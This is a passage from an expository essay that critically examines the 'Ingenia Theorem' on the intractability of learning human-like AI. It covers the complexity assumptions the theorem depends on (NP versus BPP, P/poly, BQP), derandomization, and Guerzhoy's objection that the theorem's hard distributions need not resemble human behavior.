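A deterministic version therefore has to give up something, most naturally the requirement to rule out slow programs. Hardness results for partial MCSP, the problem of finding a small circuit for an incomplete truth table, never had that requirement, because a small circuit cannot do a long computation. Hirahara and Moshkovitz show that partial MCSP is NP-hard under deterministic many-one reductions if a certain family of functions exists in E, the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n). An algorithm can write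 out the whole truth table of an n-bit function in E in time polynomial in the table's length, so a reduction can compute such tables and use them as keys.

The functions must also have the "direct sum" property described earlier, with circuit sizes exponential in n. For example, if each of 20 functions has a circuit of a million gates, a circuit for all 20 must have about 20 million. The exact assumption is somewhat stronger because it also covers circuits that reuse one component many times, even though the component's size is counted only once.

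Hirahara and Moshkovitz give another sufficient condition, though it is stronger. It is essentially equivalent to the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm that, for every N, outputs an N-bit string that no program much shorter than N − √N bits can print within a given time limit. For N = 1,000,000, N − √N is 999,000. The algorithm is itself a short program that prints the string, but it takes longer than the limit allows. The chance case of Perfect-vs-Chance has no time limit, so the same strings would not work as keys there.

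Proving either condition would be a major advance. A deterministic reduction to partial MCSP must turn every unsatisfiable formula into a table that no small circuit matches, which would give an explicit function that is hard for circuits. Hirahara and Moshkovitz point out that NP-hardness under deterministic reductions would imply breakthroughs such as EXP ≠ ZPP, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time and ZPP is the class that randomized algorithms solve without error in expected polynomial time. A randomized reduction avoids this difficulty because a random table is almost always hard.

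According to Hirahara and Moshkovitz, a general method can also turn a randomized reduction for a problem in NP into a deterministic one, but the new reduction makes several nonadaptive calls instead of one. This works if some problem in E needs nondeterministic circuits of exponential size. (A nondeterministic circuit accepts an input if some setting of extra guessed bits makes it output 1.) Under this assumption, a generator can stretch a seed of about log n bits into a long string that such circuits cannot distinguish from a random one. There are only polynomially many seeds of that length, so the reduction can try them all.

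For improper learning, where the output may be much longer than the shortest good program, Goldberg and colleagues have a conditional result of this kind. Their two assumptions, about obfuscation and proof systems, give a deterministic reduction that runs in quasipolynomial time. It runs in polynomial time if promise-BPP = promise-P, the extension of P = BPP to promise problems. But they cannot write down the reduction's code, because it depends on a proof system that must exist under their assumptions but that the assumptions give no way to find.

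### The randomness that remains in the testing loop

Even with a deterministic reduction from SAT to Perfect-vs-Chance, the testing loop would still use randomness, because AI-by-Learning requires the learner to produce a good program only with probability δ(n) over the random samples. A deterministic algorithm would have to give the learner a fixed list of samples, and even a deterministic learner might fail on that list.

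Testing the programs also depends on randomness. To compute a program's accuracy exactly, the algorithm would have to try every setting of the sampling circuit's random bits. In the earlier example with three variables, the circuit uses more than 124,000 random bits, which gives more than 2^124,000 settings. Random sampling can easily estimate how often a circuit outputs 1, but a fast deterministic method that works for all circuits would imply promise-BPP = promise-P.

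If promise-BPP = promise-P, the testing loop can be made deterministic. The algorithm can set, one at a time, the bits that determine the learner's samples and coin flips. It gives each bit the value that it estimates leaves the better chance of ending with a program that passes the test.

Under the same assumption, an efficient learner would imply P = NP even though Hirahara's reduction uses random keys. Combining the learner with the reduction would give a BPP algorithm for SAT, and the assumption puts every BPP problem in P. But this would not make AI-by-Learning NP-hard in the textbook sense, because the assumption removes randomness from an algorithm that contains an efficient learner, while a textbook reduction has to work with any correct solver, however slow.

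## The unproved assumption that NP is not contained in BPP

The Ingenia Theorem is conditional on NP not being contained in BPP, which nobody has proved. Under that assumption, for every polynomial-time learner there is some distribution on which it fails to solve AI-by-Learning, even though a good program of the permitted size exists. An efficient randomized algorithm for SAT would make the assumption false, and the proof would then no longer rule out any learner.

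The main text of the 2024 paper states the theorem without the condition and mentions neither P ≠ NP nor BPP. Van Rooij and colleagues write that for Dr. Ingenia's problem "no tractable method exists or can exist". Their proof cannot establish this because, as explained earlier, if P = NP, an efficient learner exists for the distributions that the proof uses. An unconditional proof that no efficient learner exists for these distributions would therefore prove P ≠ NP and so solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

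The paper's argument against inevitability also depends on this assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a tractable procedure for producing it, and that the theorem turns this claim into a "logical contradiction". But because the theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, a person who claims to have an efficient method for AI-by-Learning does not contradict themselves if they accept that NP is contained in BPP. That containment would astonish most complexity theorists, but no one has disproved it.

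Other intractability research on cognition does state its assumptions. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* examines the theory that people rely on a "toolbox" of simple mental shortcuts, and proves that adapting such a toolbox to its environment is NP-hard. To extend the result to randomized processes, the paper cites two conjectures, P ≠ NP and P = BPP, which together imply that NP is not contained in BPP.

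### How the assumption relates to P ≠ NP

The assumption implies P ≠ NP, because BPP contains P, and the converse would follow if P = BPP. But nobody has ruled out that P ≠ NP is true and the assumption is false. The exponential-time class EXP contains NP, because an algorithm can try every possible piece of evidence. Mathematicians have proved that P ≠ EXP, but not that BPP ≠ EXP. If BPP = EXP, then BPP contains NP and the assumption is false. P and NP would still differ, because P = NP implies P = BPP, which would make P equal to EXP and contradict the proof that they differ.

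Almost no complexity theorist thinks we live in this world. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that P = BPP if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of exponential size, a condition most researchers find plausible. But in June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out how little anyone can prove in this area. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) mentions a question that is easier than P versus NP but still open, whether randomized polynomial-time algorithms have deterministic versions that run in subexponential time. Fortnow expects attempts to prove even this to fail.

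### What would follow if it were false

If NP were contained in BPP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse into BPP. The hierarchy extends NP with questions that alternate between "is there" and "for every". SAT involves only "is there", since the question is whether some assignment makes a formula true. A second-level question is whether some circuit of at most s gates agrees with a given larger circuit on every input. Each candidate circuit has to be checked on all the inputs, so a yes answer has no obvious short evidence.

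A fast randomized algorithm for SAT would answer such questions in two stages. Whether a candidate disagrees with the larger circuit on some input is an NP question, so the algorithm can test any single candidate. To cover all the candidates, it fixes its coin flips in advance. If the test errs rarely enough on each candidate, a random choice of flips is very probably right for all of them, as in the earlier argument about 100-bit formulas. Whether this fixed test accepts some candidate is again an NP question, so the algorithm can answer it. The same method removes the third level, the fourth, and so on.

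Most researchers doubt that so many different kinds of question are equally easy. They also have more practical reasons to believe that NP is not contained in BPP. NP-complete problems come up throughout science and engineering, and an efficient algorithm for any one of them would solve them all, yet decades of work have not produced one. Such an algorithm would also break every one-way function, and therefore most of cryptography.

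The argument from failed searches became somewhat weaker in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis (also mentioned in Aaronson 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*). Many researchers had likewise relied on that hypothesis because nobody had found a much faster algorithm for SAT. The refutation does not contradict the assumption about BPP, because a subexponential running time can still grow faster than every polynomial. One example is 2^√n, which at n = 10,000 is 2^100, or about 10^30.

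### The status at the end of 2026

No one has proved that NP is not contained in BPP. Such a proof would settle P versus NP, which was still open on December 3, 2026, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s article on proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the problem.

Experts disagree about how far away a proof of P ≠ NP is. After a run of AI results in complexity theory, Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post of November 25, 2026, that he now felt a proof was "not far". Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines.

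In the June post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow explains the pessimism with a deliberately silly algorithm for an NP-complete problem, deciding whether a network has a clique of k points, meaning k points that are all connected to one another. The algorithm computes the network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that a computer can quickly derive from the table of connections. It answers yes if two eigenvalues at prime-numbered positions in the list differ by more than 1/k. The algorithm does not work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to exclude it along with every other fast procedure, including those that have no visible connection to cliques and do not search for anything. Fortnow sees no viable way to do this. He wrote the post before OpenAI's results of October 2026, but he repeated the prediction that December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*.

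Two of OpenAI's October results do not affect the assumption, though they look relevant. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reported that a group of experts studied the proof closely. Proving the conjecture adds to the list of problems that are hard if NP is hard, but it does not show whether NP is hard.

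The other is a proof that L = BPL, which Aaronson described in the October post *The Mathocalypse*. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve with working memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. BPL is the counterpart for algorithms that can flip coins and have a small chance of error. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so such an algorithm can store only a few numbers or positions in the input. The result shows that randomness adds no power under this limit. But the algorithm that would solve SAT with the help of a learner needs far more memory. In the earlier example with three keys of 20,736 bits, it has to store 62,208 random bits while it draws samples. L = BPL therefore does not settle whether P = BPP.

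### How slow a learner would have to be

The assumption that NP is not contained in BPP excludes only polynomial running times, and some functions outgrow every polynomial extremely slowly. It therefore does not imply, as van Rooij and colleagues claim, that attempts to scale up to situations of human complexity will necessarily take an "astronomical" amount of time and samples.

NP could be outside BPP even if SAT were easy to solve in practice. For example, an algorithm that solved SAT in n^(log log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, would not be polynomial, because the exponent grows without limit. But at n = 65,536 the exponent is only 2, which gives about 4.3 billion steps, and a computer can do that many in a few seconds. The exponent reaches 3 only when n is 2^256, or about 10^77. Nobody expects SAT to be this easy, but according to Fortnow, researchers cannot prove that it has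 no quadratic-time algorithm.

The assumption also concerns the worst case. If it is true, every efficient algorithm fails on infinitely many formulas, because a table of stored answers could fix any finite number of failures. Those formulas might still be rare, or occur only at lengths very far apart.

Showing that a learner needs an astronomical amount of time on some instances requires a stronger assumption than NP not being contained in BPP. It would suffice to assume that, for some constant c greater than 0, randomized algorithms for SAT need at least 2^(n^c) steps at all large input lengths n. The reductions lengthen the input only polynomially, so the same kind of bound would hold for AI-by-Learning, with a smaller constant in place of c. The input size at which the running time becomes prohibitive would still depend on the constants.

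### Learners with built-in knowledge

Real learning systems rarely start from nothing. An engineer might begin with a network already trained on other data, and a child begins with an evolved brain. Complexity theorists model such a head start as advice, a file of polynomial length that the learner receives for each situation length n. The file may contain anything and may take any amount of time to prepare, but it must be the same for all distributions with situations of that length.

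P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm with such a file can solve in polynomial time. Equivalently, these problems have circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length. If a learner with advice solved AI-by-Learning, the algorithm built around it would solve SAT with the same advice and some coin flips. The file can also include a suitable choice of flips, by the counting argument described earlier, so NP would be contained in P/poly.

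Ruling out this kind of learner therefore requires the assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly. This assumption is stronger, because P/poly contains BPP, but it is also widely believed. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if it were false, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Suppose the question is whether for every x there is a y with some easily checked property. If NP problems have small circuits, a small circuit can also find a suitable y for each x. The question then becomes whether there is a small circuit that finds a suitable y for every x. It now begins with "there is" instead of "for every", and this change allows the higher levels of the hierarchy to be reduced to the second.

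Some research on P versus NP aims to prove that no polynomial-size circuits solve SAT. Such a proof would show that NP is not contained in P/poly, and therefore that NP is not contained in BPP, as the Ingenia Theorem assumes.

The stronger version of the theorem is nontrivial only because the learner must handle many distributions. For a single distribution, the file could contain a good program for each n, provided that K is polynomial in n, and the learner would only have to copy it out. Such a file exists whenever good programs exist, even if nobody knows how to find it. Assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly therefore cannot show that a learner with the right built-in knowledge would fail to learn human behavior alone.

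### Quantum learners

The 2024 paper allows Dr. Ingenia any present or future learning method, which seems to include methods that run on a quantum computer. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. It contains BPP because a quantum computer can flip coins. An efficient quantum learner would put NP inside BQP, so ruling out such a learner requires assuming that NP is not contained in BQP.

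Known quantum algorithms give only limited help with SAT. Lov Grover's search algorithm takes about √N steps where an ordinary search takes N. For a formula with 100 variables, that reduces about 10^30 steps to 10^15, but a formula with 200 variables still takes about 10^30. Researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better by only testing assignments. A much faster algorithm would have to exploit the structure of the formula, and nobody has proved that this is impossible.

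A quantum learner would weaken the cryptographic argument that uses RSA more than the argument from Hirahara's theorem, which does not depend on RSA. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time, so a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and learn the programs that Kearns and Valiant constructed.

| Learner | Assumption that rules it out | If the assumption is false |
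|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without coin flips | NP is not contained in BPP | The polynomial hierarchy collapses into BPP |
| With polynomial advice | NP is not contained in P/poly | The hierarchy collapses to its second level |
| Quantum | NP is not contained in BQP | No collapse is known |

The last entry differs because the earlier argument fixes an algorithm's coin flips in advance, and a quantum algorithm has no such flips to fix. Its uncertainty arises during the computation and at the final measurement. Each of the two stronger assumptions implies the one about BPP, but nobody has shown that either implies the other.

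### Does human existence count against the assumption?

In a 2026 taxonomy of skeptical arguments about language models, Guerzhoy questions whether a skeptic is entitled to assume P ≠ NP. The objection is aimed at physicalists, who hold that everything, including the mind, is physical. On their view, a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy allows that a selection effect might explain the second possibility, since only planets where the event happened have observers.

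Guerzhoy accepts that a physicalist can believe in the exponentially unlikely event without contradicting himself. But he reads a 2019 poll as showing that doubt about P ≠ NP is only "somewhat uncommon" among researchers, and he finds that doubt easier to accept than the unlikely event. Assuming P ≠ NP in this debate may therefore beg the question.

The argument works only if evolution solved AI-by-Learning, the problem the skeptic calls intractable, but evolution did not solve that problem. It had no samples of human behavior to learn from and no fixed distribution to reproduce. Organisms survived or died, and whatever language their descendants speak counts as human language because humans speak it.

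Children are a closer comparison, since they observe what people do in various situations and come to behave like them within a few years. But they start with an evolved brain, and they can ask questions and try things out as well as watch. More importantly, their success shows only that a system with a human brain can learn one family of distributions, the behavior of human communities. The theorem rules out an efficient learner that succeeds on every samplable distribution, and there is no evidence that children can learn to predict Hirahara's masked bits.

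The principle behind this reply comes from Guerzhoy's own article on the 2024 proof. SAT is NP-complete, but a particular formula may be easy to solve, for example because each of its clauses contains only two variables. One example is (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z). If x is false, the first clause forces y to be true, the third then forces z to be false, and every clause holds. An algorithm can follow such chains of forced values quickly even in very long formulas. Solving these formulas is no evidence that P = NP, and neither is producing one language-using species, if that case happened to be easy.

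Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids folds is NP-hard in several simplified models, yet the proteins in living cells fold quickly. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that evolution kept the sequences that fold reliably, which are tractable cases of a generally intractable problem. Evolution may have selected tractable cases among minds too. Protein folding shows that a natural process can be fast even when the general problem is hard, but it isn't evidence about how hard human behavior is to learn.

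Calling the event "exponentially unlikely" is also a problem, because a probability can shrink exponentially only as some quantity n grows, and life on Earth is a single case with no larger ones to compare. A blind search that tried 10^40 candidates could cover all strings of about 133 bits, but its success at that size would not make exponential search efficient.

P = NP would not explain why people exist either. A fast algorithm for NP problems would exist, but natural selection might have no way of running it. Evolution also depends on random mutation, so the first alternative in Guerzhoy's dilemma should be that NP is contained in BPP, or in BQP if quantum effects matter.

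The argument does count against the broadest claim in the 2024 paper. In their abstract, van Rooij and colleagues say they prove that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable", with no mention of samples or a distribution. Read literally, this claim covers every physical process that could create such a system, and evolution has already created one. A physicalist who accepts the claim has to explain how evolution did this. The conditional theorem doesn't raise this problem, because evolving human cognition didn't require a method that works for every samplable distribution.

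## Whether the hard cases are cases of human behavior

Nobody has shown that any of the hard distributions in the proof resembles human behavior. If NP is not contained in BPP, no efficient learner can handle every samplable distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues draw a conclusion about the one distribution that people generate, but the proof does not show that this distribution is among the hard ones. Whether human behavior is easy or hard to learn therefore remains open.

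### Two readings of the theorem

Write H for the distribution of human behavior. The Ingenia Theorem has two possible readings:

- General reading: for every polynomial-time learner, there is some samplable distribution on which it fails, even though a good program of at most K bits exists.
- Human reading: every polynomial-time learner fails on H.

The general reading doesn't imply the human one, because in the general reading the hard distribution may depend on the learner. Similarly, every dictionary leaves out some word, but they don't all have to leave out "bread". If an engineer adds a routine for the hard distribution, the theorem guarantees that the improved learner fails on another one, but none of these distributions has to be H.

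A guarantee for all distributions can also be far more pessimistic than the results on any one of them. Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the standard PAC model bounds only the upper envelope of the learning curves over all distributions. Suppose a learner makes errors in only one kind of situation, and stops making them once it has seen an example. If that situation occurs with probability p, the expected error after m samples is p(1 − p)^m. With 1,000 samples and p = 0.1, this is about 2 in 10^47. But if p can be different for each m, the worst value for 1,000 samples is about 1/1,000, which gives an error of about 4 in 10,000. As m grows, the error for any fixed p falls exponentially, while the worst-case error falls only in proportion to 1/m.

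Taken literally, the human reading is that no successful learner exists, which is false under the 2024 paper's own premises. The paper assumes that a good program of the permitted size exists, and a learner could have that program built in, as in the earlier discussion of advice, even though nobody knows how to write this learner.

NP-hardness is a property of infinite families of instances. An algorithm can store the answer to any single SAT formula, however difficult the formula is. A hardness theorem about people would therefore need a family of distributions that people could generate, or a limit on what the learner knows in advance.

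### The step that leaves human behavior behind

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues supports only the general reading, because in their sketch the learner draws its samples from the distribution in the Perfect-vs-Chance instance. Hirahara's construction produces that distribution from a SAT formula.

In the earlier example with four-bit keys, the learner would receive a pair that no person produced, with 11001011111010100110 as the "situation" and 1 as the "behavior". The situation consists of four random strings, each followed by a masked bit, and the behavior is the secret bit.

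If the learner is guaranteed to work only on H, it may return a useless program when given Hirahara's samples, even when a perfect one exists. The testing loop would then output "chance" for a satisfiable formula. The combined algorithm would therefore not solve SAT, and the learner could exist without contradiction.

Guerzhoy made this objection in a 2024 preprint and published it in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the theorem had appeared. He argues that the symbol D stands for people's situations and behaviors in the informal account, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a polynomial-time procedure can sample. The proof works if D is arbitrary, but then AI-by-Learning is a misleading name for the general problem of learning an efficient function from examples. It has been well known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some efficient functions cannot be learned.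 If D is human behavior, the name fits, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that version of the problem.

### ImageNet, brightness and easy formulas

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with image recognition. He lets D stand for the pictures and labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The proof still applies word for word, because it only requires that one can sample from D. It would follow that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, even though a neural network learned to do so in 2012 far better than earlier methods had.

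Guerzhoy's other example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a finite collection, whereas intractability concerns what happens as inputs grow. The task is to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. An image with four pixels of brightness 100, 120, 140 and 160 has an average of 130, so it counts as bright. A learner can compute the average of each sample and look for the value that separates the two labels, which is fast for images of any size. Yet the same proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

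Both examples show that "no learner handles every D" does not imply "no learner handles this D". If that inference were valid for people, it would also be valid for brightness. The examples don't refute the theorem in its general reading, since a learner for brightness doesn't solve every instance of AI-by-Learning.

Guerzhoy also applies his comparison with SAT here. SAT is NP-complete, but formulas with only two variables per clause are easy to solve. Without claiming that human behavior is similarly easy to learn, he argues that the difficulty depends on the structure of H, which the 2024 paper doesn't examine. Natural images have a hierarchical structure, for example, and a record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess. Such facts rule out many distributions before a learner has seen any data.

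Hardness on average would not show that human behavior is hard to learn, either. Hirahara and Nanashima connect average-case hardness of NP to average-case hardness of finding short programs, but the average is over randomly generated learning problems, and human behavior is not drawn at random from those problems.

### The case for a conclusion about people

A defender of the 2024 paper can argue that Dr. Ingenia doesn't know H in advance, or she wouldn't need to learn it. She has only samples, so she can trust a method only if it works for every distribution that might have produced them.

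This would justify the general reading if she knew nothing about D except that it can be sampled. But she knows that her data come from people, who usually reply in the language of the question and usually behave the same way in situations that differ in one irrelevant detail. She only needs a method that works for the distributions compatible with this knowledge. Some of those might be hard, but showing this requires a separate proof.

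Van Rooij and colleagues also use the theorem against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, because they think such a claim needs a method that is guaranteed to succeed. The theorem does refute the argument that AI will master human behavior because machine learning can efficiently learn any pattern that a small program can produce. But it doesn't refute someone who expects a particular method to work on human data because it has worked on similar data so far, since that expectation doesn't depend on a guarantee for all distributions. The expectation may still be wrong, and it falls short of inevitability. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable.

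The paper also stresses that the situations people face are open-ended. A chess program has a fixed board and a small set of rules, whereas a person can play chess, work out why the opponent left angrily, and later use the episode in a novel. The paper concludes that the theorem also covers capacities such as language and reasoning, because each applies to an unlimited range of situations.

A learning problem can be NP-hard only if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but that alone doesn't make it hard. Brightness is defined for images of every size, and addition for numbers of every length, and both are easy to learn.

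Open-ended situations do pose a different difficulty, since a system trained on today's situations may fail on tomorrow's. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which trained models were perfect on new examples from their training distribution but fell to chance on examples from another. AI-by-Learning leaves this problem out because it tests the program on the same distribution that supplied the samples.

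The paper also uses the open-endedness argument to reject a piecemeal approach, in which engineers would model one capacity at a time and then combine the models. It argues that if modeling the parts and assembling them were both tractable, modeling the whole would be too, which the theorem rules out. The logic is sound, but the theorem rules this out only if it is read as a claim about human behavior.

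The paper's most general defense is that its result is a lower bound. Dr. Ingenia's task is an easier version of the real one, so if it is intractable, the real one must be too. The bound is valid only if none of the changes to the real task make it harder. Requiring success on all samplable distributions does make it harder, so the result is, as Guerzhoy puts it, "not a real bound". Someone who wanted to show that French is hard to learn could grant the student perfect recordings and unlimited lessons. But if the student also had to learn every possible code and cipher, the difficulty of that task would not show that French is hard.

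### How the authors have used the theorem since

Van Rooij, Guest and their coauthors on the 2024 paper do not appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, as theories of the mind or as substitutes for their own thinking. It cites the theorem as having shown that training AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, and it doesn't mention the objection about D or the assumption about NP and BPP.

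Some of their claims go further than those of 2024. They wrote then of the next few decades, but in the article they predict that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a news item about the article, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The theorem gives no running time for any particular size of situation, so it cannot support a comparison with the lifetime of the sun, even if it is read as a theorem about human behavior.

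The article concedes in a footnote that AI systems may predict human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not "in a domain-general sense". This is reasonable and fits the success with ImageNet. However, the definition of AI-by-Learning contains nothing that corresponds to a domain, general or narrow. If some distributions of human behavior are learnable, one needs a criterion to separate them from the rest, and the proof doesn't supply it.

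Other arguments in the article don't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest note that people could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them. A system that predicted behavior perfectly might likewise fail to explain it. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of cognition, whether or not human behavior is hard to learn.

### Defining the human distribution

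Proving some version of the human reading would require a mathematical description of human behavior. Guerzhoy counts this among the main challenges, because a reduction can use only properties that its author has stated precisely. The only formal condition in the 2024 paper, that one can sample from D, is too weak to distinguish human behavior from other behavior, since a procedure that prints random letters also satisfies it.

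The proof doesn't need to describe H completely. It would be enough to define a family of distributions, argue that people could generate each of them, and show how to turn every SAT formula into a member of the family. The learner's guarantee would then have to hold only for this family.

The reduction would also have to produce the samples. This is simple for Hirahara's distributions because a circuit generates them. If each distribution mixed hard cases with ordinary human life, the reduction would have to imitate ordinary life too. A program that can do this exists if computationalism is true and human thinking is tractable, but nobody could write the reduction down.

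Guerzhoy says that the 2024 paper doesn't prove that people are so varied that H is almost arbitrary, but that such a proof would be very interesting. It might also avoid these problems.

### People who carry out algorithms on paper

A more promising repair starts from people's ability to follow instructions. If a person can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, then some human behavior consists of the outputs of hard functions.

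People could produce answers that follow Hirahara's distributions exactly. For the formula (x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3), party 1's key has 20,736 bits. Suppose a volunteer has this key on a secret sheet. Every day the volunteer receives a new input of 124,422 bits, finds the two strings that belong to party 1, compares each with the key and writes down the label. At one bit per second, the comparisons take about eleven and a half hours. Volunteers with other sheets could do the same for other formulas, using more keys where necessary.

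How hard these answers are to learn depends on whether the recorded situation includes the secret sheet. If it does, a short program can predict every label by carrying out the volunteer's procedure. The procedure is the same for all keys, so the engineer could just write it down.

If the data contain the volunteer's working but not the sheet, the learner can recover the key. Suppose the volunteer marks each position where the key and the string both have a 1. Wherever the string has a 1, the presence or absence of a mark reveals the key's bit. Each string therefore exposes about half of the key. After 20 strings, or ten days of work, each bit has a 1/2^20 chance of still being hidden, and the chance that at least one of the 20,736 bits is still hidden is about 2 percent.

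The task is as hard as Hirahara's theorem implies only if the data leave out both the sheet and the working. But then the volunteer has information that the learner lacks. Guerzhoy compares this to predicting messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Nobody can predict such messages without the pad, and he doesn't consider this a natural or interesting learning problem. The comparison is inexact because the volunteer uses the same key every day, so enough samples determine the answers in principle. Guerzhoy accepts that one might draw such distinctions, but says somebody has to make the argument.

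He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms. Working memory is small, and the algorithms people do follow may all be close to ones that already exist as computer code. If that code is in the training data, learning may be easy. This doubt matters less than it seems, because the repair needs only one general procedure and many possible secrets.

A bigger problem is that such behavior is rare. Suppose one situation in a million requires a label of this kind, with two possible answers. A program that guesses in these situations and is perfect everywhere else is right 99.99995 percent of the time. As Guerzhoy points out, the repair matters only if the hard situations are important in themselves.

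It also matters whose behavior the learner has to match. Van Rooij and colleagues allow D to come from one individual or from a group. If D comes from one volunteer, only that volunteer's label is correct. But an engineer who wants a humanlike system would presumably accept anything a person might do, and a person with a different sheet might write the opposite label. Both labels would then be humanlike, which the definition rules out because it requires at least one behavior to be unacceptable.

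### Inductive bias

Every learning method favors some of the programs that fit its data over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks use the same weights in every part of an image, so they can recognize a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. This helps with photographs, where a dog may appear anywhere, but it wouldn't help with Hirahara's inputs, where each position has its own key bit.

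According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. For any particular computable function, however, some method does well. A proof that human behavior in particular is hard to learn would therefore have to rule out biases that happen to suit people, including ones nobody has thought of. It could not rule out all of them, because a learner that simply prints a stored program for the behavior has the most suitable bias possible.

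A meaningful claim could be that no learner whose code is shorter than a certain number of bits can learn H in a given time. The claim would depend on how much of human behavior engineers must build into the learner and how much it can learn from data. Guerzhoy allows that engineers may never find a good bias for human-level AI, and he compares the question to David Hume's problem of induction. Whether a learner can use regularities in past data to predict new cases depends on what our universe is like, so an argument that it cannot must include evidence about our universe.

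### Treating complexity as chance

A learner may also do well on complicated data without working out how it was generated. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, explains this by distinguishing samplable distributions from computable ones. A distribution is samplable if an efficient procedure can draw samples from it. It is computable if an efficient procedure can also calculate the probability of the next bit, given the bits before it.

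Every computable distribution is samplable, since one can draw the bits one at a time. The converse fails if one-way functions exist. For a one-way function f, one can easily sample the string f(x) followed by x, by choosing x at random and then computing f(x). But calculating the probabilities of the bits of x given f(x) would amount to inverting f.

A language model calculates the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text, so it represents a computable distribution. Fortnow treats its weights as advice, since they take a lot of computation to find but can then be used for every input. The data may come from a samplable distribution that no such model can match. His main theorem concerns what the best model does in that case.

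The theorem uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. Suppose the seeds have 128 bits, the outputs have 1,000 bits, and different seeds give different outputs. Someone with unlimited computing time could describe each output by its seed, in 128 bits. A model that treats the outputs as coin flips needs 1,000 bits, or 872 more. Fortnow proves that any efficiently computable model that does at least as well as this one must be almost identical to it. (The model may use advice, but it must give every string at least a tiny probability.)

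The proof compares the number of bits a model needs to encode a string with the 1,000 bits the coin-flip model needs. An efficient algorithm can calculate this difference, so its average must be nearly the same for the generator's outputs as for real coin flips. No model can average fewer than 1,000 bits on real coin flips, so no efficient model can average noticeably fewer than that on the generator's outputs.

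Applied to people, this suggests that a model could be humanlike without predicting what a person will do. Suppose someone memorizes ten random words, which hold about 129 bits of randomness, and uses them as the secret key of a pseudorandom function to answer yes-or-no questions. A model that answers by flipping a coin would be wrong half the time, but no efficient judge without the key could tell its answers from the person's, as long as neither is asked the same question twice. The model fails by the standard of AI-by-Learning, which accepts only the person's own answer, but succeeds if it only has to convince an ordinary judge in conversation.

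Fortnow gives a counterexample to the claim that training will find the best model, based on a cipher such as AES, a widely used encryption standard. If the data consist of encrypted messages followed by the originals, a model with the key in its weights can calculate all the probabilities, but an efficient learner that always found such a model would break the cipher. The general reading of the Ingenia Theorem gives the same kind of limit. Neither shows whether learning human behavior is one of the hard cases.

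### Testing the claim on real choices

Van Rooij and colleagues make a checkable claim about existing systems when they write that the AIs engineers produce necessarily "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". That standard is so low that a program that always gives the same answer probably meets it.

Suppose there are eight possible behaviors and two are acceptable in each situation, so the chance level is 25 percent. Each behavior is then acceptable in 25 percent of situations on average, and unless all eight are acceptable equally often, at least one is above that average. If saying nothing is acceptable in 40 percent of situations, a program that always says nothing beats chance by 15 percentage points. If people say nothing in 30 percent of the samples, a learner can discover this by counting.

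In Hirahara's distributions, the secret bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a learner can't beat chance by always guessing the more common value. Human behavior is hardly ever so evenly balanced. The low standard strengthens the general reading, since some distributions defeat even a learner that only has to beat chance slightly, but it makes the human reading easier to refute. A higher standard would fit the ordinary meaning of "humanlike" better, and the proof doesn't address whether people's behavior is hard to learn by that standard.

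The paper also predicts that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". This is compatible with very high accuracy. About 10^30 different situations can be encoded in 100 bits, so a program that is right in 99.9 percent of them is still wrong in about 10^27.

Centaur, a language model adapted to predict people's choices, is a harder test than a fixed answer. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained it on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They report in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) that it predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also remained accurate after some changes to the experiments, such as new cover stories.

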